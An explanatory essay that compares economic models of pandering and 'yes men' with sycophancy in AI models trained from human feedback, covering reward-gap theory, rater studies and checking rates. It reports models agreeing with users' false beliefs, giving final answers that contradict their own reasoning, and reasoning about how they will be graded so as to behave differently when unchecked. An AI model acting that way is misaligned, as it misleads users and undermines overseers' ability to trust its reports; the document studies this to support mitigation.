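# Remedies for pandering in institutions and their counterparts in AI training from feedback

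## What pandering is and how AI models are trained on feedback

People pander when they give the advice or take the action that an evaluator already favours, even though they have better information that supports a different choice. The evaluator is whoever decides their reward, such as a manager who sets a bonus, a voter who grants another term, or a client who renews a contract. Economists have studied pandering since at least the early 1990s, mostly in firms and governments, and have proposed several ways to discourage it.

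Companies train AI models partly on people's judgements of their answers, and the resulting models often agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy. Institutions and AI companies must both find a way to reward an adviser based on the judgement of someone who knows less, without teaching the adviser to repeat that person's opinions.

### Pandering, dishonesty and responsiveness

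Pandering requires a private signal, meaning information the adviser has and the evaluator lacks. The adviser must also have some idea of the evaluator's prior, which is what the evaluator believes before hearing any advice. An employee who has no information of his own and therefore agrees with the boss is not pandering.

Plain dishonesty usually serves the liar's own interest. A mechanic who invents a fault to bill for the repair would do so whatever the customer believed about the car. Pandering follows the evaluator's belief, so its direction changes when that belief changes, and the adviser and evaluator may largely agree about what should happen. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) analyses an adviser who recommends one of several projects to a decision-maker. The two place the same value on each project, but the adviser ignores what the decision-maker would gain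 by rejecting them all. When rejecting them all is moderately attractive, the adviser favours projects that look good to the decision-maker, even where a different one would be better for both.

A panderer also does not have to say anything false. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) describes a boss who is convinced that a deal will close and an employee who has met the clients and is nearly certain that it will not. The employee says that things "might not work out but there is still hope". He has not endorsed the boss's view, but what he says is closer to it than what he believes, and the boss ends up worse informed than he could have been.

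Pandering is harder to separate from legitimate responsiveness. A client who asks for a blue door should get a blue door. In politics, Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, count it as pandering when an official chooses an action because it is popular rather than right for society, and they concede that some people would call this "responsiveness". They object that voters delegate decisions to representatives who can decide better than voters can, and an official who simply carries out public opinion throws that advantage away. But they see value in elections that push an official with her own aims to serve the public's aims instead. So an adviser can properly defer to the evaluator's goals without deferring to the evaluator's mistakes about how to reach them.

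Another complication is that the evaluator's opinion is often evidence. An experienced manager's hunch about a project contains some information, so an honest adviser should move somewhat towards it. Determining how much movement is too much requires a formal model.

### Prendergast's model of "yes men"

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, supplied the best-known model of pandering. A manager wants to estimate a quantity, such as the right value of a design parameter, and has a rough private view of it. She asks a worker to investigate. His findings become more accurate the harder he works, but she cannot observe his effort, so she needs a way to pay for accuracy. As the economist Robin Hanson explains in *Why Yes Men*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, if nobody will ever learn more about the quantity than these two estimates, the manager can only pay the worker according to how close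 his estimate is to hers. De Bettignies and Zabojnik (2013), in *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations*, likewise describe the worker as earning the reward when his report is close enough to the manager's estimate.

The scheme makes sense so far because both estimates track the same truth, so a worker who investigates carefully will on average land nearer the manager's view than one who guesses. But the worker may also pick up a hint of what the manager thinks, perhaps from a remark in a meeting. He then uses that hint to bias his report towards her estimate, as Prat (2005) summarises the result in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*. This happens because the manager pays for effort that she cannot see, and it doesn't require her to be vain or enjoy flattery.

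A small example with invented numbers shows the size of the distortion. Call the true value X and the manager's private view M.

- The worker's signal is X plus some noise, and it comes out at 10.
- The manager's view M is X plus some noise of its own. The worker does not see it.
- The worker's hint is M plus further noise, and it comes out at 4.

The three noise terms are independent, each has variance 1, and nobody has any prior information about X.

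Suppose first that the worker wants the best estimate of X. His signal is one noise term away from X, so its variance is 1. The hint is two noise terms away (the manager's error and the error in the hint), so its variance is 2. The correct weights are the inverses of the variances, 1 and ½:

(1 × 10 + ½ × 4) ÷ (1 + ½) = 12 ÷ 1.5 = **8**

Now suppose that he wants to come as close as possible to M, because that is what earns the money. The hint is only one noise term away from M, so its variance is 1. His own signal is now two noise terms away (his error and the manager's), so its variance is 2. The weights change places:

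(½ × 10 + 1 × 4) ÷ (½ + 1) = 9 ÷ 1.5 = **6**

The worker's move from 10 to 8 is ordinary learning from a colleague's opinion, while his further move from 8 to 6 is pandering. Without any hint, his honest estimate and his best-paid report would both be 10, so the pay scheme would do no harm. With a perfectly clear hint of 4, his honest estimate would be 7 but his best-paid report would be 4, which would not reflect his own investigation at all.

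A shrewd manager who sees through this can only partly correct for it. Suppose she knows that the worker reports one third of his signal plus two thirds of the hint. She knows M, so she can subtract M's share from the report. She cannot subtract the noise in the hint, because she does not know what the worker overheard or how he interpreted it. The pandering report gives that noise twice the weight of the signal. Her own estimate of X has an error variance of 1. If she combines it with an honest report of 8, and knows how the worker arrived at it, the variance falls to about 0.56. With the pandering report, it falls only to about 0.83. Pandering therefore removes well over half of the benefit of hiring the worker, even when the manager knows he is doing it.

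Prendergast concludes that the urge to conform causes inefficiency even when workers are indifferent to risk, that it probably leads firms to centralise decisions, and that some firms do better to give up incentive pay in order to keep workers honest. The conclusion depends on which contracts the firm can write. Ewerhart and Schmitz argue in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (2000) that an optimally designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports. According to Nyman and Cummins in *Information Management in Rank-Order Tournaments*, competition for promotion can also produce yes men when the supervisor has a strong prior opinion and little information arrives afterwards.

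Hanson objects that Prendergast's model is unrealistic. In the model, a manager should hide her opinion until the last possible moment, because a worker who knows it has no reason to investigate. But real bosses with yes-men tend to make their opinions plain. Hanson suggests that they may be displaying dominance, or that their own bosses may take agreement between a manager and her staff as a sign of competence. If he is right, the evaluator sometimes has a motive to invite pandering, and a remedy that relies on her cooperation will work less well in practice than in theory.

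### Career concerns

The same behaviour can arise without a bonus scheme. An adviser has career concerns when he wants people to think him able or well-intentioned because his future rewards depend on it. In Prat's model of experts this is the adviser's only motive, since his payoff is the evaluator's belief that he is good at his job. Another invented case shows why that encourages conformity. An evaluator thinks A is true with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. Able advisers read the evidence correctly 90% of the time, weak ones 60% of the time, and the two kinds are equally common. If the evaluator takes reports at face value and never learns the truth, an adviser who says A raises her estimate of the chance that he is able from 50% to about 53%, while one who says B lowers it to about 47%. An adviser whose evidence points to B therefore has a reason to say A, even though, if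 he does not know which kind he is, he should think B twice as likely as A. Career concerns can also encourage defiance. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, describe people who defy an instruction in order to look talented, when they alone know how accurate their own information is.

### How developers train models on feedback

A language model can give many answers to any prompt, some more probable than others. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes answers that people rate highly more probable. It has four steps.

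1. The developer draws two or more answers to the same prompt from the model.
2. A human rater reads the answers and marks the better one.
3. The developer collects many such comparisons and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a numerical score.
4. The developer adjusts the original model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour.

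*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the widely used Bradley–Terry version of step 3, in which the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by two points wins about 88%.

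In the ideal case, step 4 gives each answer a new probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is its score and β measures how hard the developer optimises. Suppose one type of answer initially makes up 20% of the model's output and scores one point more than everything else. Its share rises to about 40% at β = 1 and about 83% at β = 3. A modest preference among raters can therefore come to dominate the trained model's output. Developers can also use the reward model without any retraining, by drawing N answers, scoring them and returning the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-N, and a larger N has much the same effect as a larger β.

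In the terms used for institutions, the language model is the adviser and the rater is the evaluator, though from step 4 onwards the reward model replaces the rater. Some of the judgements can come from AI instead of people. Anthropic trained the reward model for Claude 2, its 2023 assistant, on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness, according to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023).

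No step in this procedure checks whether an answer is true. Truth affects the reward only to the extent that raters recognise and prefer it. The reward model can also absorb raters' biases, which is the premise of *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). Other kinds of training do include a check. For instance, when a model writes a program, the developer can run tests on it and reward the model if the program passes.

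### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied view even when that view is wrong. Some researchers also use the word for excessive praise or emotional validation, but the narrower sense is the one that corresponds to pandering. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia measure it by how often a model's answers agree with a false belief conveyed in the prompt. This leaves out errors the model would have made anyway.

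Measured rates depend heavily on the model and the test. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a simple statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. Botas and colleagues use a graded measure that would detect the behavior of the employee with the doomed deal. They vary how strongly the user seems to believe a claim and record how far the model's expressed support for it moves in response. A score of 0 means the support does not move, and a score of 20 means it moves about a fifth as far as the user's view. Among flagship models in August 2026, scores in conversation ran from roughly 0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. When the user assigned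 a task that took the claim for granted, scores ran from 17 to 70, even though the test kept only tasks where the truth clearly mattered. A model that corrects people in conversation may therefore still carry out instructions that rest on the same mistake.

A user's opinion can be evidence too, so a model's shift toward it can parallel the step from 10 to 8 in the worked example. To account for this, *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asks a model for a probability in three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed third party's opinion, and with the same opinion attributed to the user. It counts as sycophancy only the additional shift when the opinion is attributed to the user.

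Researchers disagree about what causes that shift. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) borrows from economics by treating the model as an agent with a private signal. The paper's sycophancy rate runs from 0, where the model always reports the signal, to 1, where it always follows the user. As evidence that the model has such a signal, the paper describes cases in which a model's written reasoning reaches one conclusion but its final line gives the opposite answer, which closely resembles the behavior of a yes-man.

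Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, doubt that approval explains so much of sycophancy. They gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic factual questions along with a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user. Telling a model that only a private grader, not the user, would see its answer made little difference. On their account, the model gives an unsupported assertion too much weight as evidence. The experiment bears on what drives the answer when the model produces it, but leaves open whether rewards for agreement during training gave the model the habit.

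### Five remedies and their AI counterparts

Economists have proposed five main remedies for pandering, and AI developers and researchers have a similar device for each:

- **Judge advice by later outcomes.** The counterpart is an outcome reward, which depends on whether the result proved correct or useful, as when a program passes its tests.
- **Hide the evaluator's opinion.** The counterpart is blinded rating, which keeps the opinion that a model could flatter away from the model, the rater or both.
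- **Reward dissent.** The counterpart is a change to the reward itself, such as the penalty on agreement that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive.
- **Use several evaluators.** The counterpart is a panel of raters or reward models. Debate is a related device, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge and only the winner earns a reward.
- **Insulate the adviser.** The counterpart is training in which the reward does not depend on the approval of users or raters.

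## Where a feedback-trained model resembles a yes-man and where it does not

Prendergast's worker slants his report toward his manager's view because she can pay him only for matching it. Economists designed their remedies for advisers in that kind of position, so it matters whether training from feedback produces agreement in a similar way. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues trace the process in two stages, from raters' choices to the reward model's scores and from those scores to the trained model's answers.

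### From raters' choices to a reward gap

When a user states something false, some of the model's possible answers agree with him and the rest correct him. Only mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind, show how a rater values agreement against correction. For each mixed pair, Shapira and colleagues take the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer and convert it to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the probability that they choose the correcting answer. Their measure of rater bias is the average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs.

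If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters and the developer has unlimited comparisons, this average equals the reward gap g, which is the mean score of the agreeing answers minus the mean score of the correcting ones. For instance, if raters choose agreement 60% of the time in every mixed pair, the gap is about 0.4. If the formula fits badly, the average and the gap can differ, and a small bias toward agreement no longer guarantees a positive gap.

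Counting wins can mislead. Suppose four in five agreeing answers are tactful and beat corrections 65% of the time, while one in five is so fawning that it wins only 5% of the time. Agreement then wins 53% of mixed comparisons, but g is about −0.09 because log-odds weight lopsided defeats heavily.

Raters who favour agreement with a falsehood may find the agreeing answer kinder, or they may share the user's misconception. When kindness is the reason, they can prefer agreement whether the user makes a claim or denies it, so a developer cannot cancel the bias by balancing the two sides in the data.

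### From the reward gap to the model's answers

As before, training weights each answer by e^(βr), with r its score and β the strength of optimisation. Write A = 1 for an agreeing answer and A = 0 for a correcting one. The rate of agreement after training is the average of A × e^(βr) divided by the average of e^(βr), with both averages taken over the model's answers before training. Subtracting the original rate gives Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues:

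change in agreement = covariance of A and e^(βr) ÷ average of e^(βr)

The covariance is positive, and agreement with false views rises, exactly when agreeing answers have a larger average weight e^(βr) than correcting ones. If p is the share of agreeing answers before training, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between those two average weights. When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in agreement is roughly β × p(1 − p) × g, where g is the reward gap. Under light optimisation, the sign of g therefore determines whether agreement rises or falls.

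Heavier optimisation gives more influence to the highest-scoring answers. In the example with tactful and fawning answers, training reduces agreement very slightly while β is below about 0.1. At β = 1 it raises agreement from 20% to 27%, because the fawning answers have almost disappeared and the tactful ones outscore the corrections. Shapira and colleagues show that the reverse can also happen, by constructing a case in which a few outstanding corrections eventually outweigh a positive average gap.

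The factor p(1 − p) explains why a confident model drifts little. If, before training, a model almost always corrects a false claim, it gives few agreeing answers for the reward to favour. The table extends the earlier 20% example to other starting rates, again assuming that every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting answer.

| Agreement before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 3 |
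|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 95% |
| 20% | 40% | 83% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% |

Confidence is good protection against light optimisation, but it weakens as β grows. Confidence also requires more than knowing the fact. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers picked 15 famous poems that every assistant in the study could attribute correctly. When asked to analyse each poem in a prompt that named the wrong poet, the assistants frequently went along with the wrong name. The relevant quantity for the theorem is how often a model holds to the truth after the user has contradicted it.

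### Tests on public reward models

To find out how common positive gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took questions from existing tests of general knowledge, common misconceptions and mathematics. In each prompt, the user either tentatively suggested an answer or challenged the model's first reply by asking whether it was sure. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, instructing the model to support the user in 64 of them and to put accuracy first in the other 64. They scored the answers with three public reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

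The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, so increasing model size did not help within the range tested. Style may explain part of the difference in scores, because answers written to support the user probably also sound warmer, and the experiment did not control for tone or length.

The researchers also tested whether the gap predicts behaviour by applying best-of-N to a separate model based on Llama 3. Drawing more answers increased agreement with the user's mistake on prompts with a positive gap and reduced it on prompts with a negative gap. The same model also agreed with users more often after reinforcement learning than before.

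These results support the mechanism, though they come from small public reward models rather than the ones leading companies use. The reward also favoured correction on most prompts. Whether a whole round of training makes a model more sycophantic depends on the mix of prompts and the size of the reward gaps.

### What raters reward in practice

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* provides early evidence about the raters themselves. The Anthropic researchers asked GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public collection of human comparisons, in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected the raters' choices with the others held constant. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's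 chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

The same researchers wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. It scored a persuasive agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the user's mistake usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer beat them 45% of the time. The agreeing answers had an advantage because each was the best of 4,096 attempts. The 95% figure therefore indicates how often highly optimised flattery could win, and an ordinary model's agreeing answers would win less often.

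Crowd-workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Their mistakes could have come from persuasive writing or from misconceptions of their own, but not from vanity, because they were judging replies to somebody else.

Later work finds a weaker and less consistent bias. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreement is often correct, so a count of agreeable answers mixes good advice with flattery. The Meta researchers graded answers in three sets of human comparisons and calculated the share of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in hh-rlhf, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and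 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruits raters from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three.

Much of the preference was for agreeing with claims that deserved agreement. The datasets diverged on invalid claims about morality or relationships, where the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in hh-rlhf and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So how strongly raters reward flattery seems to depend on who they are and what the developer asks them to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even justified agreement could teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward. The theorems do not cover this risk because they assume a reward model flexible enough to fit each prompt separately.

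Users' ratings of whole conversations suggest that people like a model less when it corrects them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and tested the resulting versions on benchmarks and on people. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for a strongly sycophantic version. Yet in studies with about 400 participants, people rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The sycophantic versions scored no higher than the uninstructed one, so users seem to have penalised disagreement without rewarding flattery. The tasks were policy discussions and email-writing, so participants were not choosing falsehoods over facts. They may simply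 have disliked the accurate version's manner.

Replacing people with an AI judge does not necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 desirable qualities, such as supportiveness and empathy, chosen because a judge was likely to confuse them with agreement. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model under each set of instructions, and again under instructions that favoured the opposite quality. The difference in unwarranted agreement was 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps and 2.95 after 1,000. Qualities picked at random sometimes increased unwarranted agreement and sometimes reduced it, so the experiment shows that grading instructions can lead to sycophancy, but not how often this happens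 when developers train models.

### How much sycophancy comes from feedback

A model may be sycophantic before any rater has compared its answers. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of text and then to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage in three models whose developers publish the intermediate versions (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3), using three tests for a total of nine comparisons. In all nine, the sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

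SmolLM3 agreed with users' stated opinions 71.4% of the time after its initial training and 91.8% after fine-tuning on examples. Preference training left the figure unchanged. The largest increase after fine-tuning occurred in OLMo 3, whose score on the same test rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a later stage that rewards answers a computer can check. This suggests that outcome rewards do not automatically reduce sycophancy.

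These findings are compatible with the amplification theorem, which describes what optimisation adds to a model's existing habits and predicts a small or negative effect when corrections score higher on most prompts. But Yang and colleagues undermine the claim that human preferences are the main source of sycophancy, at least in these relatively small open models. The Anthropic researchers had also seen sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. They observed that training should have removed it if the reward model had strongly discouraged it, but it persisted. Feedback can therefore be at fault for failing to remove sycophancy even when it did not cause it.

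Rates of sycophancy in recent commercial models vary widely. Techzine (2025) reports that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic's Claude models were regularly sycophantic and sometimes confirmed delusions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, whose rates of unwarranted agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic analysis that found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, rising to 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic's own automatic classifier made those judgements, and in most of these conversations the company has no factual answer to check them against.

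### How training differs from an institution

A developer can commit to a reward rule in a way that a voter or manager often cannot. In the earlier example of career concerns, an adviser who reported the less likely answer lost standing because the evaluator reasonably inferred that he was less able. The evaluator could promise in advance to think equally well of dissenters, but she could not make herself believe it after hearing the report. A developer writes the rule before training starts, and the software applies it whatever anyone thinks of the model. The rule can subtract points for agreement with false claims, as Shapira and colleagues propose. The software applies a bad rule just as consistently, as OpenAI learned from the excessively flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025.

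Training can also select agreeable answers even if the model does not plan to please anyone. Best-of-N sampling leaves the model unchanged and picks the highest-scoring of several answers, so agreement rises wherever agreeing answers score best. The possibility of an audit can deter an official from pandering before any auditor arrives, but training adjusts a model only through rewards the developer has actually applied. Accuracy checks must therefore happen often enough to change the average reward.

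That contrast may weaken as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded. A model that reasons this way could change its behavior depending on whether it expects to be checked.

A firm that punishes an employee harshly for mistakes must pay him more or lose him. A model has no salary and cannot leave, so a developer can impose large penalties without facing that choice. Some institutional remedies, however, rely on an adviser who cares about being right once nobody is pressing him to please, and no one has established that language models have such a preference. If a developer removes approval from the reward and puts nothing in its place, then under the formula, the model's answers stay as they were before feedback training, including whatever sycophancy it had learned from examples.

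Prendergast recommends that some firms give up the reward. A developer would also lose more by doing this than a firm would, because a model needs the training signal to learn what the signal was meant to teach, while a worker still knows his trade without a bonus.

An employee usually learns the opinions of one boss, while one trained model serves millions of users with conflicting opinions. Training therefore rewards the model for following whatever view the prompt reveals, since no fixed position would flatter everyone. Extra information about the user can strengthen the effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user directly before the user's message, unwarranted agreement rose in all 14 models, by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

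Reputation does less to restrain pandering when a model serves many users, because each user sees only their own conversations and not the contradictory advice the model gave to others. The developer can compare conversations across users and change the model for everyone at once, which spreads a mistaken remedy as quickly as a successful one.

The developer can also run the same case again and change only the user's opinion, which a manager can almost never do because she cannot erase her analyst's memory of what she thinks. Anthropic's researchers asked assistants to assess the same piece of writing, first with no opinion attached and then with the user saying that he liked or disliked it. The assistants' comments became more positive or more negative to match. A paired test like this measures the opinion's influence directly. But an opinion may contain evidence, so to judge how much of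 the change was reasonable, the developer also needs the correct answer or a comparison such as the one in *BASIL*.

### The objection about motives

Calling a model a yes-man can suggest that it wants approval, and some of the literature encourages this reading. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares the incentives of RLHF with those at the court of China's late Qin dynasty and describes models as exploiting human approval. Hryszko (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, interprets sycophancy as appeasement of a user who is both a source of reward and a possible threat, although he claims only that the behaviour is similar, not the mechanism. The objection to this reading is that training adjusts probabilities, so economic results about people with careers to protect may not apply to it.

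*Epistemic Traps* (2026) formally treats the model as a rational agent that wants good feedback but misunderstands its raters. The agent can represent their preferences only as a single scale from honesty to agreement, so it cannot consider that raters might value each separately. On this account, sycophancy is a rational choice based on a mistaken belief, and curing it would require evidence that corrects the belief.

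The amplification argument does not depend on motives. Theorem 1 concerns the probabilities and scores of answers, and it would hold for any system that a developer optimised in this way. Both the worker and the model are rewarded more for agreeing than for correcting. A remedy that works by reducing that difference should also work in training, whether or not the model has anything like a motive. Remedies that depend on an adviser's fear of exposure, sense of duty or concern for reputation need separate evidence that they would work in training.

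This reply is limited because a reward gap explains only what optimisation changes. If the gap is zero, light training leaves agreement where it started, and the open models that Yang and colleagues tested started with high agreement. To lower agreement in such a model, a developer needs a reward that scores corrections above agreement.

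## Judging advice by how things turn out

The most direct way to reward corrections more than agreement is to find out who was right. If Prendergast's manager learned the true value of the design parameter before paying the bonus, she could compare the worker's report with that value instead of her own estimate. The worker would then care about her opinion only as evidence of that value. But the truth often emerges late or not at all, so how well this remedy works depends on how likely the truth is to emerge before the evaluator settles the reward.

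### Elections with occasional feedback

Maskin and Tirole work out how likely that has to be for an elected official who can serve two terms. In each term the official chooses between two actions, only one of which is right for the public, and she knows which. Voters believe that one of them, the popular action, is right with probability p, which is above 50%. With probability π the official is "congruent", meaning she wants what voters would want if they knew what she knows. Otherwise she wants the opposite. Voters cannot see which kind of official they have. After the first term they either re-elect her or replace her from the same pool. In the second term the official does whatever she prefers, because she faces no further election.

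In the first term, choosing her preferred action is worth 1 to an official, and staying in office is worth δ. If δ is below 1, she follows her own preference whatever the voters think, so pandering requires a δ above 1. Before the election, voters learn with probability q whether her action was right. If they learn this, they re-elect her only if it was right.

Suppose that voters who learn nothing re-elect her only if she chose the popular action. A congruent official who knows that the unpopular action is right then compares two payoffs:

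- The unpopular action gives her the 1 she gets from acting on her preference, but she keeps office only if the truth emerges. Her payoff is 1 + δq.
- The popular action gives her nothing now, but she keeps office unless the truth emerges. Her payoff is δ(1 − q).

She panders if the second payoff is at least as large as the first, which means δ(1 − 2q) ≥ 1. Every other official has a stronger reason than she does to choose the popular action, so when this condition holds, they can all choose it. Maskin and Tirole call this full pandering. It cannot happen once q reaches 50%, however much officials want to stay in office, because the right action then gives them at least as good a chance of re-election as the popular one.

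Feedback can also discipline an official who does not share the public's aims. Suppose voters re-elect her unless they learn that she did the wrong thing. If she does the right thing, she is certain to keep office, which is worth δ to her. If she does the wrong thing, which she prefers, she gains 1 but loses office with probability q, so she expects 1 + δ(1 − q). She therefore does the right thing if δq ≥ 1. Maskin and Tirole describe her as pandering to future voters, who may know more than today's.

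Take δ = 3, p = 0.7 and π = 0.8, and count one point for each right action. Both conditions then change over at q = 1/3. Under full pandering the public expects p + π = 1.5 points, because the first action is right only when popular opinion is right, and the second only when the official happens to be congruent. When feedback disciplines officials, the first action is always right and the public expects 1 + π = 1.8. (An official who never faced re-election, like a judge, would deliver 1.6.)

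The two thresholds coincide only at δ = 3, as this table shows.

| Value of office, δ | Full pandering is possible when | Full discipline is possible when |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | q is at most 25% | q is at least 50% |
| 3 | q is at most 33% | q is at least 33% |
| 5 | q is at most 40% | q is at least 20% |

An official who badly wants to stay in office is therefore harder to stop from pandering but easier to discipline. At δ = 5 and q = 30%, either outcome can occur, depending on what voters and officials expect of each other. Neither outcome can occur at δ = 2 and q = 40%, where congruent officials do the right thing and the others sometimes do it when it is also popular.

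Since discipline makes every official behave well in the first term, voters learn nothing about who is congruent, and in the second term one official in five acts against them. This matters for AI because good behaviour under checks is weak evidence of good behaviour without them. Maskin and Tirole note that full discipline breaks down if the model has a continuing succession of officials instead of a single two-term episode.

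Governments can create bodies such as the US General Accounting Office to evaluate officials' work, which makes voters more likely to learn before the next election whether a decision was right. Maskin and Tirole suggest that these monitors are usually independent of voters because an accountable monitor might pander too. A developer who uses an AI judge to check answers has the same problem if the judge is sycophantic.

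### How often a developer must check

A simple illustration carries the argument over to training. Suppose a user states something false, and the developer checks the model's answer against the truth with probability q. A checked answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An unchecked answer goes to a reward model, which gives agreement g more points than correction. Correcting the user then earns an average of q, and agreeing earns (1 − q)g. Correction earns more when

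q > g ÷ (1 + g)

For g = 0.3, the threshold is about 23%. Raters who choose agreement 60% of the time produce a gap of about 0.4, as shown in the previous section, which raises the threshold to 29%. At g = 1, the developer must check half of such answers.

The developer can instead make each check count for more. If a checked answer earns v points when right, the threshold falls to g ÷ (v + g), which is under 3% for g = 0.3 and v = 10. Training would then be noisier, because about three answers in every hundred would determine most of what the model learns. A third option is to remove the bonus for agreement, g, from unchecked answers, so that any positive q is enough in theory.

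All of this assumes that the model cannot predict which answers the developer will check. Suppose half the prompts are about arithmetic, where the developer checks 80% of answers, and half are about personal decisions, where he checks 5%. The average is 42.5%, above the 23% threshold. Yet the model gets the most reward by correcting users about arithmetic and agreeing with them about personal decisions, and it can distinguish the two by topic alone. It can learn to do this without deliberate deception, because training rewards the two kinds of answer separately.

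Random audits would avoid this problem, but a developer can only audit what he can check, and that depends heavily on the topic. The wording of a prompt may also reveal that the answer will be checked, particularly to models whose written reasoning already refers to how they will be graded.

### Late and mistaken verdicts

In Maskin and Tirole's model, q is the probability that the truth emerges in time for the election, so evidence that arrives a year later does not count towards it. Snyder (2011), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes how Earl Warren, while seeking re-election as governor of California in 1950, proposed a law requiring state employees to swear that they were not Communists. Seven months earlier, he had denounced a similar oath for university staff. According to the political economist Kenneth Shotts, Warren's later writings show that he knew the law violated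 the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably not work. But voters were frightened, the polls favoured such measures, and the election was near.

Shotts had used the case in a 2001 paper with Brandice Canes-Wrone and Michael Herron. Their incumbent wants to look talented, whereas Maskin and Tirole's wants to look well-intentioned, but in both models the incumbent's behavior depends on whether voters learn the results before they vote. In training, the corresponding deadline is when the developer computes the reward. It may take years to learn whether advice on changing careers was good, and by then the developer will have replaced the model that gave it.

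Feedback that arrives in time may still be wrong. In later work with Scott Ashworth, Shotts modelled news media that are unbiased but make mistakes. Snyder explains that voters in the model re-elect an incumbent who makes a popular choice "unless he is proved wrong", but re-elect one who makes an unpopular choice only if he is proved right. An incumbent who favours an unpopular but correct policy may fear that the media will mistakenly condemn it. More attentive media can therefore increase pandering, although Shotts says that effective media usually reduce it. Media that criticise only obvious errors sometimes do better, because the incumbent then has less to fear from an honest but unpopular choice.

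Errors raise the required checking rate in training too. Suppose the checker in the illustration is wrong with probability e, whichever answer it grades. Correction then earns q(1 − e) on average, while agreement earns (1 − q)g + qe, so the threshold becomes g ÷ (1 − 2e + g). With g = 0.3, a 10% error rate raises the threshold from 23% to 27%, and a 30% error rate raises it to 43%. At 50%, the check carries no information, so no amount of checking will help.

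The average error rate can also hide a worse problem, which is that the checker may make the same mistakes as users. An answer key that contains a common misconception is wrong on the very questions where users are likely to share it. The error rate e is 100% on those questions, so every check rewards agreement with the misconception. A developer who wants to reduce sycophancy therefore needs a checker whose mistakes are unrelated to what users tend to believe.

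### Experts who want to look able

Experts may not report everything they know, even when their advice is judged promptly and accurately. The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen studied experts whose reward is the audience's opinion of their ability. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) summarise one of their 2006 results as showing that, outside special cases, the incentive to lean towards what the audience already believes rules out fully truthful reporting.

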